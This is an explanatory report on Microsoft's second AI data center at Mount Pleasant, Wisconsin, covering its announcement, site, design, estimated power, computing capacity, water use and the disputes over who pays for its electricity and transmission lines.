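# Microsoft's second AI data center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin

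## What did Microsoft announce, and how is the second data center related to the first?

Microsoft's second AI data center in Mount Pleasant, a village in Racine County, Wisconsin, is a $4 billion complex under construction at County Roads KR and H. Microsoft (2026) expects to complete it in 2028, and *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) still gave that date in October. The first data center, which Microsoft calls Fairwater, is next door and has been fully operational since June 2026. Microsoft originally pledged $3.3 billion for it. Fairwater holds GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing when a company trains or runs an AI model.

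### The announcement of September 2025

Microsoft announced the second data center on September 18, 2025, at an event in Racine. In *Made in Wisconsin*, posted the same day, the company committed another $4 billion over three years to a facility "of similar size and scale" to the first, bringing its total pledge for Wisconsin to more than $7 billion. The State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers, Microsoft Officials Announce New $4 Billion Investment in Mount Pleasant* (2025) puts the cost at about $4 billion by the end of 2028.

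Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told the audience that they could "pretty much think of everything as doubling". The remark comes from a Wisconsin Public Radio report, WPR's *Microsoft announces $4B investment in second data center in Racine County* (2025). It fits the money, and it does not fit the permanent jobs. Microsoft expected around 500 full-time employees at the first data center and around 800 across both, so the second would add about 300. (Smith's own range that day was 800 to 900.)

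On display boards for a public open house in June 2026, Microsoft (2026) forecast about 500 "employees and contractors" by the end of that year and around 800 with the second data center, so the 800 probably includes people who are not on Microsoft's own payroll. The boards put hiring to date at 379 full-time operational employees, with over 100 more in other full-time positions. But in a press release dated the day of the open house, Microsoft reported nearly 550 full-time employees on site, more than the 500 forecast for the end of the year. Either hiring had exceeded the forecast or Microsoft counted different groups of people in the two documents.

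Construction employs far more people than operation does, but for a shorter time. Almost 10,000 workers helped build the first data center, with more than 3,000 on site at the daily peak. Microsoft told the state that the second should need a similar workforce.

The plan for the second site predated the announcement. The village's plan commission approved grading there in April 2024 and a full complex of buildings in July. That September, BizTimes' *Microsoft gets approval for third portion of Mount Pleasant data center campus* described the first site, the second and a third one further north as portions of a single $3.3 billion project. A year later, Microsoft tied the $3.3 billion to the first data center alone and presented the $4 billion as additional. Some of the "additional" money may therefore pay for buildings that the local business press had included in the original figure. It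 is unclear whether Microsoft ever meant that figure to cover them.

### The land

Mount Pleasant had a lot of land ready for a large industrial tenant because Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, built much less there than it had promised. Foxconn had promised a plant for LCD screens and 13,000 jobs. To support the plant, the village created a special tax district, which uses growth in property tax revenue to repay public spending on the site. By early 2025, Foxconn said it employed more than 1,000 people in the village, where it makes data servers.

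In March 2023, Microsoft proposed a $1 billion campus on 315 acres of the district, which it would buy for $50 million. FOX6's *Mount Pleasant Microsoft data center approved by village board* explained that Foxconn did not own the land but had to consent to the sale because it held a right of first refusal. Kelly Gallaher, an opponent of the Foxconn project who was then running for village president, guessed that a data center would employ 60 to 80 people at most. This was far too low for the first data center, although even 800 jobs would be a small fraction of what Foxconn had promised.

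Microsoft bought another 1,030 acres from the village and a private owner in December 2023. Smaller purchases then brought its total to nearly 1,800 acres by September 2024, according to BizTimes' *Microsoft buys another 166 acres in Mount Pleasant for nearly $50 million* (2024). By January 2025 it owned almost 1,900. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project* (2025) lists the three sites where the company had begun work by then. The phase names below come from Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* (2026).

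| Site | Microsoft's name | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 215 acres at 90th Street and County Road KR | Phase 1 | First data center, operating |
| 115 acres to the west, at County Roads KR and H | Phase 2 | Second data center, under construction |
| 791 acres at Durand Avenue | Phase 3 | Northern expansion, outside the $4 billion |

*Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, a technical post Microsoft published the week of the announcement, lists the first data center at 315 acres, a widely repeated figure that differs from the 215 acres in this table. The 315 acres are all the land in Microsoft's original 2023 purchase, and the village counts 215 of them as the first construction site. The second site's 115 acres are not part of that purchase, which lies between the railroad and 90th Street. The second site is west of the railroad, and its other boundaries are County Road H, County Road KR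 and Lamparek Creek, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2024).

The second site must therefore be on land Microsoft bought later, most likely a 241-acre tract along County Highway H. Microsoft paid $36.5 million for the tract, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft completes purchase of 1000 acres on Mount Pleasant site*.

The two complexes appear similar in size. The first has three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet. For the second, the commission approved 1,297,160 square feet in July 2024, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Plan Commission Meeting Minutes* (2024), and Microsoft's June 2026 boards also show three buildings due for completion there. The 2024 floor area is weaker evidence of similarity than the building count, because Microsoft paused work in early 2025 to reconsider the design.

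### How a Fairwater data center works as one machine

An ordinary cloud data center runs many small, unrelated jobs, such as websites and email, whereas training a large AI model is a single job spread over many GPUs. Each GPU processes a slice of the training data, then has to exchange results with all the others before they update the model together. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of this exchange is slow, the remaining GPUs sit idle. Much of the Fairwater design therefore aims to move data between chips quickly and keep the chips close together.

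Each rack, or cabinet of servers, in the first data center holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A connection called NVLink joins them at 1.8 terabytes per second and gives every GPU access to 14 terabytes of pooled memory. This lets a model too large for one chip spread across the rack, and software can treat the 72 chips more or less as one very large chip. Microsoft says a single rack produces 865,000 tokens (short pieces of text or other data) per second.

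Microsoft groups racks into pods. Within a pod, each link between racks carries 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, roughly an order of magnitude less than NVLink. The switches form a "fat tree", a branching network with as much capacity near the trunk as at the tips, so every GPU can send data to any other at full speed without congestion. Further links connect the pods. Microsoft's post puts the number of GPUs in the resulting machine at tens of thousands in one passage and hundreds of thousands in others.

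Accounts of the network design also differ. The September 2025 post described two kinds of link between racks, InfiniBand (a specialist technology for supercomputers) and the more common Ethernet. Two months later, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), written for the opening of a Fairwater site in Atlanta, described two tiers of Ethernet and did not mention InfiniBand.

Cable length matters at these speeds because even light takes a noticeable time to cross a large building. Fairwater buildings therefore have two storeys, so a rack can connect to racks above and below it as well as to those nearby on the same floor. This shortens the average cable run.

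Racks packed this tightly produce more heat than moving air can carry away. Each Fairwater rack draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes use on average. Pipes bring cold liquid directly into the servers, and the heated liquid flows out to cooling units along the sides of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, chill it before it returns. Microsoft fills this closed loop once, during construction, and the same liquid keeps circulating. The system covers over 90% of the first data center's capacity. The rest is conventional servers cooled by outside air, with some water on the hottest days. Liquid cooling saves water and also helps make the single machine possible, since without it the racks would have to stand further apart.

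The last step is to join sites in different states. Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber-optic network, the AI Wide Area Network (AI WAN), to connect the first data center to the one in Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025. Microsoft splits the work over this distance because no single place offers enough land and power. It says AI developers can divide their traffic between the networks inside a site and the AI WAN as needed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has described the aim as running one training job across all the sites, though he also expects the same machines to be used for answering users' requests and generating training data.

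### What ties the second data center to this design

Almost everything in that account concerns the first data center or the one in Atlanta. Microsoft has published much less about the second data center at Mount Pleasant and has not plainly called it a Fairwater. The June 2026 release uses the name Fairwater only for the first data center and calls the other "Microsoft's second facility".

The best first-hand evidence that the second data center is also a Fairwater is a remark by Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business. In *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview, Guthrie told the podcast host Patel that the AI WAN connects Atlanta to Milwaukee, "where we have multiple other Fairwaters being built". Mount Pleasant is a short drive south of Milwaukee. "Multiple" means at least one Fairwater besides the first, and the second data center is the obvious candidate because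 its foundation work was then under way. Another candidate is a further building on the campus, which the research group Epoch AI tracks by satellite. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) records a concrete foundation for that building in September 2025.

Other descriptions are consistent with this but add little independent support. The Wall Street Journal reportedly called the second data center another Fairwater, and Epoch AI lists it as Building 2 of "Fairwater Wisconsin". The governor's release describes the Mount Pleasant campus as part of "a distributed training supercomputer spanning multiple locations". That description covers the whole campus and dates from when the first data center was still months from opening. It is decent evidence of what Microsoft intended for the site, but it doesn't establish how the company will connect any particular building.

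Microsoft has not announced a direct link between the two Mount Pleasant data centers, though one would be natural to build. It has announced such a link in Atlanta, where Guthrie said the existing Fairwater and another under construction nearby will share a "one petabit network". If that means a petabit per second, it equals the full-speed traffic of 1,250 GPUs at 800 gigabits per second each. That is a very large connection between two buildings, but 1,250 is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Microsoft advertises, so the pair would behave more like two closely coupled clusters than a single one. Microsoft has said more generally that the AI WAN will eventually reach other Fairwater sites under construction around the country.

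Microsoft also hasn't named the chips for the second data center. If it copied the first, it would use Nvidia's GB200 servers, which will be old by 2028, and there are signs that the company wants to avoid that. When Microsoft paused work on the site, it cited "recent changes in technology" and their possible effect on the design. Nadella similarly told Patel that later Nvidia chips will need very different power and cooling, so building everything to one specification would be a mistake. The second data center could easily share the first one's general layout but contain different racks, with more computing power in the same floor space.

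Microsoft also has not said who will use the second data center. It names OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants as users of the Fairwater network in general. In an outside estimate, Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of the Wisconsin campus.

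## How large will it be?

The second data center will probably be about as large as the first, using roughly 450 megawatts (MW) of electricity at full load and 2.8 million gallons of water a year. Its computing capacity is harder to predict because Microsoft hasn't named the chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will equal about 443,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but newer chips could double that. Microsoft's $4 billion figure almost certainly leaves out most of the cost of the chips, which would probably bring the total nearer to $14 billion.

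IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a large cloud company's site needs 1.2 times its IT power when everything runs at full load. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip, which Epoch AI sets at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This peak is theoretical, and chips run slower on real work.

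### Power

Published figures for the first data center range from about 338 to 450 MW. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives the lowest, and FOX6's *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter* gives Microsoft's own maximum. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin lists the highest figure, which Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant*, a page of notes on the site, traces to a newspaper report.

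| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 337.6 MW | CRN | "Capacity", probably IT power |
| 369 MW | Epoch AI | IT power, estimated from outside |
| 400 MW | FOX6, citing Microsoft | Maximum electricity needs |
| 450 MW | Clean Wisconsin | "Energy capacity", probably facility power |

Most of the spread comes from mixing the two measures. Multiplied by 1.2, Epoch AI's 369 MW becomes 443 MW of facility power, close to 450, and CRN's 337.6 MW becomes 405, close to Microsoft's 400. The remaining gap of about a tenth could be rounding or a design change. CRN's figure is the least reliable of the four, because the data halls it lists, at 194.4 and 43.2 MW, add up to 237.6 MW, exactly 100 less. A digit may be wrong, or the list may be incomplete.

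The best available figure for the two data centers together is about 900 MW. Subtracting the first leaves 450 to 500 MW for the second. Microsoft said its needs might reach 900 MW in a few years, according to FOX6, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to invest $4B to build second data center facility in Wisconsin* (2025) put the total at more than 900 MW. Industrial Info Resources' *Microsoft to More Than Double Billions in Spending* (2025) noted that CNBC had attributed the number to Brad Smith, and suggested that it could be just a doubling of 450 MW. If so, it is weak evidence about the second data center's design.

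WPR gave a number ten times larger. Its report on the September 2025 announcement cited a Clean Wisconsin analysis that put Mount Pleasant and another project, in Port Washington, at 3.9 gigawatts (GW) together. According to WPR, Smith said that number could rise to around 9 GW once both of Microsoft's data centers were fully operational.

The 9 GW figure is almost certainly a slip for 0.9 GW. The Port Washington project will need up to 3.5 GW, according to USA Today Network's *Wisconsin data center boom will demand massive water, energy resources* (2026), which leaves about 0.4 GW of the 3.9 GW for Mount Pleasant. Doubling that gives about 0.8 GW, close to 0.9. FOX6 reported that 900 MW was about 16% of We Energies' capacity, so 9 GW would exceed the utility's entire capacity. Microsoft also told WPR in January 2026 that all its Mount Pleasant campuses would use around 2 GW once fully developed.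 None of these reports quotes Smith's exact words on the number, so it is unclear whether he misspoke or WPR misheard.

### Computing capacity

Microsoft gave no exact GPU count at the time of the announcement, even for the first data center, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* noted. The most detailed public figures are therefore Epoch AI's estimates.

Epoch AI starts with satellite images, which show when buildings go up and the cooling units, backup generators and substations around them. Air-quality permits often give the number and size of the generators, which companies tend to size for the site's full load. Company statements fill some of the gaps. Where the cooling equipment is visible, Epoch AI estimates IT power by inferring each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, multiplying by the number of units, and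 subtracting an allowance for heat that does not come from computers.

To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch AI works out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. It divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's peak speed to get the site's total, and converts the total into H100-equivalents.

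Subtracting the first data center from Epoch AI's July 2026 projection for the pair gives an estimate for the second:

| | First data center | Both | Second, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 446,000 | 889,000 | 443,000 |
| IT power | 369 MW | 737 MW | 368 MW |
| Capital cost | $14.0 billion | $27.9 billion | $13.9 billion |

The last column nearly repeats the first, so Epoch AI seems to have treated the second data center as a copy of the first. This is a reasonable guess because Microsoft promised a "similar size and scale", but the estimate therefore adds little independent evidence about the second data center.

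The assumption matters most for the chips. Epoch AI thinks the first data center uses Nvidia's B200. For the northern expansion, it projects 3.64 million H100-equivalents from 1,526 MW, about twice as much computing per megawatt as the first data center. At that ratio, the second data center's 368 MW would supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the second data center to open in early 2027, but Microsoft says 2028, which makes newer chips more likely.

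Microsoft says a rack of 72 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, or just under 2 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment, so 369 MW would run roughly 166,000 GPUs. Smith spoke of hundreds of thousands in the first data center alone, so either he rounded up a lot or Epoch AI's power estimate is low.

### Cost

Epoch AI estimated the $13.9 billion cost by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, not by adding up contracts. Of that $38 billion, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. For 368 MW, this comes to about $9.6 billion for computing equipment and $4.4 billion for everything else.

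Microsoft's $4 billion is close to the second of those amounts. Microsoft does not say in its announcement whether the money covers the chips, but it is hard to see how it could. On Epoch AI's figures, the computing equipment would cost more than twice the entire commitment. Even at half that price, it would leave nothing for the building. Similarly, Microsoft pledged $3.3 billion for the first data center, while Epoch AI puts its construction cost at about $4.4 billion and its full cost at $14.0 billion.

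A more recent figure supports the same conclusion. WPR's *Microsoft Doesn’t Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact* (2026) put Microsoft's investment in Mount Pleasant at $20 billion, without a breakdown. Microsoft expects all its campuses there to total 2 GW, equivalent to about 1.7 GW of IT power. By Epoch AI's rule, that much would cost about $20 billion to build without the computing equipment and over $60 billion with it. The close match with the lower estimate may be a coincidence, but $20 billion is far too little for campuses of that size with their chips.

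In its June 2026 release, Microsoft also estimated that it would spend $4.7 billion locally on data center construction in Wisconsin between 2024 and 2028. This figure is easy to confuse with the $4 billion, but it covers more than one building, including the first data center. It probably overlaps heavily with both the $3.3 billion and the $4 billion, so adding it to them would count much of the same money twice.

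### How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the second data center, that gives a range of 263 to 515 MW. The construction cost would then be between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion, which matches Microsoft's $4 billion figure fairly loosely. An unfinished building could easily be harder to estimate than the average site.

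Epoch AI initially treated the equipment outside the first Fairwater data center as evaporative cooling towers. Its cooling model then produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI called unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled. Epoch AI now lists the cooling model among the bases for its estimates at some sites, as in its *Google Omaha* entry, but not for Fairwater.

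The projections for the whole campus have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW by late 2027, when a fourth building would open, with each building using around a gigawatt. (Four buildings at a full gigawatt each would use 4 GW, so at least one must have been smaller.) Epoch AI warned that these estimates were more speculative than its others. By July 2026, it projected 2.263 GW for 2028, from eleven buildings.

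The 3.3 GW was facility power and the 2,263 MW is IT power, so the cut is smaller than the almost one third it appears to be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put facility power at around 1.3 times IT power, while Epoch AI now assumes 1.2 times for large cloud companies. At those ratios, the new projection is 2.7 to 2.9 GW of facility power, which is 11% to 18% lower than the old one but still well above the 2 GW that Microsoft gave in January. The projection for the second data center probably fell much more, from around a gigawatt to about 440 MW.

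Epoch AI notes that MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026, far more than the 900 MW for the two data centers. MISO may have been allowing for the northern expansion, or for an earlier and larger design. Epoch AI does not resolve the difference.

### Water

The city of Racine, whose utility supplies the site, forecasts that the first data center will use 234,000 gallons on a peak day and 2.8 million gallons a year. The annual figure equals only 12 days of peak use, which is plausible because the few servers cooled by outside air need water only above 85°F. Microsoft says its existing Wisconsin buildings with this kind of cooling use water for cooling less than 5% of the year, or at most 18 days.

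Racine released the forecasts in September 2025, two days after Midwest Environmental Advocates sued for them. Another group, Milwaukee Riverkeeper, had requested them in February. The City of Racine (2025) said the release was delayed while it checked that disclosure would not breach any contracts.

Press accounts of the records give no separate forecast for the second data center. Later phases would raise the campus's water use to 702,000 gallons on a peak day and 8.4 million gallons a year, according to WPR's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025). Redman (2025), in *Racine releases records showing Microsoft data center would use 8 million gallons*, ties the increase to more substations coming online. Both totals and the wastewater forecasts are three times those for the first data center. Someone appears to have multiplied the forecast for one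 phase by three.

Adam Freihoefer, an official at the state's Department of Natural Resources, has since said that Microsoft reported 468,000 gallons of water for the hottest days and an average of roughly 15,000 a day, according to WPR. These figures probably cover two phases, since each is about double the figure for the first data center. If so, the second would add 234,000 gallons on a peak day and 2.8 million a year, which agrees with Smith's statement, reported by SiliconANGLE, that it would use a similar amount to the first.

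The remaining third is presumably for the northern expansion. Microsoft still gives 8.44 million gallons of water a year for the full campus, although Epoch AI projects twice as much IT power in the expansion as in the first two data centers combined. Microsoft says its newest data centers use water mainly for drinking, handwashing and restrooms, which could explain the low figure. Or perhaps nobody has updated the forecast since the plans changed.

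Microsoft told the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel that about 6 million of the 8.44 million gallons of water return to the municipal system, USA Today Network reported. The company also said it would replace the water in its closed loop about every six years.

These are small amounts for Racine. *2025 Report on Water Diversion* (Islam, Hartzog and colleagues, 2026) reports that the city's utility pumped an average of 15.6 million gallons a day in 2025. The second data center would use in a year what the utility pumps in a little over four hours. Its use on its peak day would add about 1% to what the utility pumps on its busiest day of the year.

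Generating the data center's electricity will likely require far more water than the data center itself uses. Racine's forecasts leave this water out, as Kertscher (2026) pointed out in a fact check for Wisconsin Watch. Gas plants withdraw roughly 2,800 gallons per megawatt-hour, according to USA Today Network, so they would withdraw about 30 million gallons a day if they supplied all 450 MW around the clock. Scaling down Clean Wisconsin's estimate for Port Washington gives about 7 million gallons a day. By either estimate, power plants would withdraw more water in a day than the data center itself uses in a year, although they return most of it.

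## Who will supply its electricity, and who will pay for it?

We Energies, the electric utility that serves Mount Pleasant, will supply the second data center's electricity. Under an April 2026 state ruling, Microsoft must pay the full cost of any power plants that We Energies builds for it. Federal regulators have yet to settle a dispute among Microsoft, two utilities and a consumer group over who will pay for the new high-voltage lines.

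The second data center does not appear to have separate terms for its electricity. The state ruling covers every customer of this size, and the agreements on high-voltage lines cover Microsoft's whole expansion at Mount Pleasant. The second data center's share of the cost is not public.

### Why one customer could raise other people's bills

Supplying a data center takes power plants, high-voltage lines to carry electricity across the region, and local substations and wires to bring it to the site. A utility normally pays for these up front and recovers the money from all its customers over decades. This works well when no single customer accounts for much of the demand. But if a utility builds a power plant for one data center and the data center closes early, its other customers have to pay off the plant.

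We Energies' parent company, WEC Energy Group, expects demand across its utilities to grow by 3.4 GW between 2026 and 2030 (Schwartz, 2025). The second data center, at roughly 450 to 500 MW, would account for about a seventh of that growth. WEC raised its capital spending plan by $8.5 billion when it announced this forecast.

The cost of the local connection is the easiest to assign because the connection serves only one customer. We Energies bills very large customers directly for their own substations and wires, and this has caused little argument. Most of the conflict has been over power plants and high-voltage lines.

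### Power plants

In March 2025, We Energies asked the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (PSC), which regulates the state's utilities, to approve special rates for very large customers. It had drafted the rates with Microsoft and Cloverleaf, then the developer of the Port Washington project. According to WEC Energy Group (2025), the rates were meant to keep other customers from subsidizing the very large ones. WPR's *We Energies says electric rates for data centers should cover infrastructure costs* quotes Bobby Hollis, Microsoft's vice president of energy, as saying the rates would ensure that the company was "paying our own way".

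The law firm Fredrikson (2026) explains that the proposal combined two rates. One charges the customer for the local connection, transmission, administration and the electricity We Energies buys for it, and requires a ten-year commitment. The other charges the customer for new power plants built to serve it, and lasts for the life of each plant, or at least 20 years for wind and solar.

For each new plant, We Energies offered two ways to pay. Under "full benefits", the data center would pay all the costs and receive all the benefits. Under "capacity-only", it would pay 75% of the costs and other customers would pay 25%, or $250 million on a $1 billion plant. Those customers would presumably have received some of the plant's value, such as revenue from the electricity it sold, but they would also have shared the risk that the plant was a bad investment.

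The Citizens Utility Board (CUB), which represents residential and small business customers, objected to that 25%. Its director, Tom Content, also wanted longer contracts, stronger financial guarantees and a lower size threshold, according to WisBusiness' *Customer advocates seeking changes to We Energies’ data center rate proposal*. Kate Phillips, a lawyer for WEC, replied that a "safety valve" would adjust the 75–25 split if a plant cost more than projected. A data center that closed early would also have to pay off the remaining book value of any plant that We Energies could not use for something else.

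The PSC mostly sided with the critics. On April 24, 2026, it approved the rates with major changes (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff*, 2026).

| Term | We Energies' proposal | PSC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum commitment | 10 years | 15 years |
| Smallest customer covered | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| Data center's share of new plants' cost | 100% or 75% | 100% |

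With the threshold lowered to 100 MW, the second data center qualifies whether or not We Energies counts it separately from the first. At 450 to 500 MW, it might have fallen just below the original limit if counted separately.

The PSC also argued that rejecting the proposal would have been worse for other customers, because data centers would then have received service with no special safeguards. This is plausible, since the PSC doesn't control whether anyone builds a data center.

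### Does Microsoft have to post security?

Because a 15-year commitment is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, the PSC required data center developers with credit ratings below A- to post cash or letters of credit. In June 2026, We Energies asked the PSC to reconsider the requirement (Wisconsin Watch, *We Energies asks Wisconsin regulators to ease data center credit standards*, 2026).

The request mainly concerned Oracle, a partner in the Port Washington project. Oracle's BBB credit rating is below A- but still investment grade. An Oracle subsidiary would have to post more than $100 million a year. We Energies argued that Oracle was very unlikely to default, that the rule would discourage investment in Wisconsin, and that the power plants would keep their value for other customers even if Oracle did default.

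Consumer advocates doubted that a BBB rating was safe enough. Steve Kihm, CUB's chief economist, had noted in earlier testimony that the energy trader Enron had a BBB rating a year before its 2001 bankruptcy. Maria Chavez of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the Port Washington and Mount Pleasant projects both need new, dedicated power sources, which puts more of other customers' money at risk. In July, the PSC declined to reopen the case, according to Clean Wisconsin's *State rejects bid to reopen AI data center tariff case*.

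The rule probably costs Microsoft nothing, because it has long held the highest possible credit rating, AAA, far above the cutoff. The rule would matter if Microsoft's rating fell below the cutoff, or perhaps if a subsidiary without its own rating signed the contract.

### Gas and solar power

Before proposing the special rates, We Energies applied to build gas plants at Oak Creek and in Kenosha County, partly to serve Microsoft. The plants were part of a gas infrastructure package costing more than $2 billion. The PSC was still reviewing the package in spring 2025 and approved both plants later that year.

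Content told WPR that he wished We Energies had applied for the rates first, so that regulators would know who was paying before they considered the plants. Dan Krueger, a WEC executive, replied that the company had to order some equipment long before construction and that the rates had taken months to negotiate. The plants are also meant to serve other industrial growth in the area, so Microsoft may not pay for all of them, and it is unclear how much it will pay.

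In its September 2025 announcement, Microsoft promised to match every kilowatt-hour it uses from fossil fuels with one of carbon-free energy supplied to the grid. It counts a 250 MW solar farm in Portage County, in central Wisconsin, toward this promise.

The farm can supply only a small part of the campus's electricity. If it runs at 20 to 25% of its capacity on average, a reasonable assumption for Wisconsin, it will produce 0.44 to 0.55 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The two data centers would use about 7.9 TWh a year if they drew 900 MW around the clock, so the farm would supply 6 to 7% of that. Actual use should be lower, because 900 MW is Microsoft's estimate of its maximum needs.

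The promise covers only the share of electricity that comes from fossil fuels, which is unknown. If it were half, Microsoft would have to match about 3.9 TWh a year, which would take seven to nine solar farms of this size. Even with this matching, the data centers would depend at night on whatever other plants were running.

Under the rates We Energies proposed, a data center could pay for new wind or solar farms, but only through the utility, which would earn a return on them. We Energies opposed letting these customers generate their own power on site. A Microsoft spokesperson told WPR that the proposal would also let the utility cut supply to very large customers when the grid is under stress.

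### High-voltage lines

American Transmission Company (ATC) owns the high-voltage grid in eastern Wisconsin. It expects to spend more than $500 million to upgrade the Mount Pleasant connection, according to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC's plans to add $2B+ in transmission* reports that ATC's planned projects tied to data centers across the state would cost $2.63 billion to $2.98 billion, though ATC says it would have needed one of them, a $423 million project, even without the data centers.

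The PSC cannot simply order ATC to bill Microsoft, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission charges. FERC's formula divides ATC's costs among local utilities according to how much power their customers use. The costs include a profit for ATC's shareholders, whose allowed return on equity was 10.48% in 2025, according to the Wisconsin Watch reporter Kiefer. We Energies then passes its share on to its customers, and transmission makes up about 10% of their bills.

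Other customers can be worse off under this formula even if the data center eventually pays a lot. ATC starts charging for a line while still building it, when the data center may not be drawing any power and so has no share to pay. In January 2026, PSC staff estimated that by 2028 We Energies' other customers would have paid $112 million to $117 million more for the new infrastructure than the data centers it serves would have.

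A data center that uses less power than forecast causes a longer-lasting problem. PSC staff estimated how long We Energies' data center customers would take to pay back the transmission upgrades:

| Share of forecast demand used | Years to pay back |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 75% | 21 |
| 50% | 45 |

Halving demand more than quadruples the payback time, presumably because financing and other costs continue while payments are smaller. At 75% of forecast demand, payback would take longer than the 15-year commitment.

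PSC staff suggested charging data centers for their full forecast demand even if they used less. Content called this an "elegant solution". We Energies opposed it at first, arguing that it departed from the federal formula, and offered to work out a similar arrangement with ATC. The PSC nevertheless required a minimum transmission charge in April. In late July, ATC and We Energies asked FERC and the PSC to approve an agreement for Mount Pleasant, according to Schulz (2026), in *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs*.

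### How the minimum charge would work

Under the general method in ATC's *Large Load Cost Allocation Business Practice* (2026), We Energies pays ATC a monthly charge during construction for the cost of financing the new lines, plus related taxes. In ATC's example, the charge on an average balance of $220 million is about $1.7 million a month. Once the lines are ready, We Energies pays for all the capacity it requested, even if the data center uses less. We Energies can then pass these charges on to Microsoft.

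Suppose We Energies requests 400 MW for a data center and ATC's standard rate is $5,000 per megawatt per month. (Both numbers are invented.) The full charge is then always $2 million a month:

| Demand counted in ordinary charge | Ordinary charge | Minimum charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | $0 | $2.0 million |
| 300 MW | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 400 MW | $2.0 million | $0 |

The minimum charge is just the top-up. ATC uses this money to reduce what it collects from utilities generally, which benefits other customers.

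The top-up matters even for a data center that uses all the power it requested, because the ordinary charge lags behind use. ATC bases each calendar year's charge on demand in the twelve months ending the previous August. If the second data center began drawing power in October 2028, its demand would not enter the ordinary charge until 2030. The minimum charge would cover the period before then, provided the lines were ready.

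The agreement runs for 15 years after ATC completes all the lines. If We Energies ends the agreement early, it owes the standard rate on all the requested capacity for the remaining years. In the invented example, ending the agreement five years early would cost $120 million. ATC also caps the total at what it would need to collect for the new lines over their useful life. After that, the minimum charge stops but the ordinary charge continues.

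### The dispute before FERC

On August 21, 2026, Microsoft and CUB filed protests against the agreement. Microsoft complained that it would end up paying under an agreement the utilities had negotiated without consulting it. It was especially suspicious because ATC and We Energies are affiliates. WEC Energy Group owns We Energies and is ATC's largest shareholder. Microsoft also said the agreement gave it no clear way to question what ATC spent on its behalf.

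Some of Microsoft's objections concern its own costs. According to Utility Dive, Microsoft argued that large customers could pay twice for the same infrastructure and that the termination fee would be a windfall for ATC. Customers might pay twice if the PSC's minimum charge and ATC's both applied to the same capacity, though it is unclear whether Microsoft meant this. The fee could be a windfall because it depends on the standard rate and the years remaining, not on the lines' remaining value. ATC caps the fee, but the cap is based on a lifetime of charges, which includes decades of profit and taxes, so it could be far above that value.

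Microsoft also argued that the agreement would not protect We Energies' ordinary customers from paying for the lines. That spring, it had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure its data centers require. Microsoft's argument about customers helps its case for reopening the terms, but CUB reached a similar conclusion without that motive.

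CUB was concerned that ATC's standard rate is too low for customers this large. The rate reflects the cost of the whole grid, not of the particular lines a data center needs. In the example above, We Energies would pay $360 million over 15 years. If the new lines cost more than that over the same period, other customers would have to make up the difference. CUB said the agreement would probably improve on existing practice but would almost certainly recover too little.

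This is hard to reconcile with the PSC staff estimate that data centers would repay the upgrades in about ten years at full demand. The estimate covers all of We Energies' data center customers, so the result for Mount Pleasant alone could differ. CUB is also worried about ATC customers outside We Energies' territory.

Of the two protesters, Microsoft asked FERC to send the agreement to a settlement judge or else reject it, and CUB asked for one set of rules for all large data centers in ATC's territory. The PSC told FERC that the agreements improved on past practice but that "additional work is needed" to make transmission rates fair.

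ATC and We Energies say the agreements protect other customers by making those who cause a cost pay for it. ATC also presents them as an answer to orders that FERC issued in June 2026. According to the law firm White & Case, those orders told the country's six regional grid operators to justify or reform how large customers connect to the grid and pay for it. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the operators filed their replies in November. New regional rules could eventually replace or change ATC's approach.

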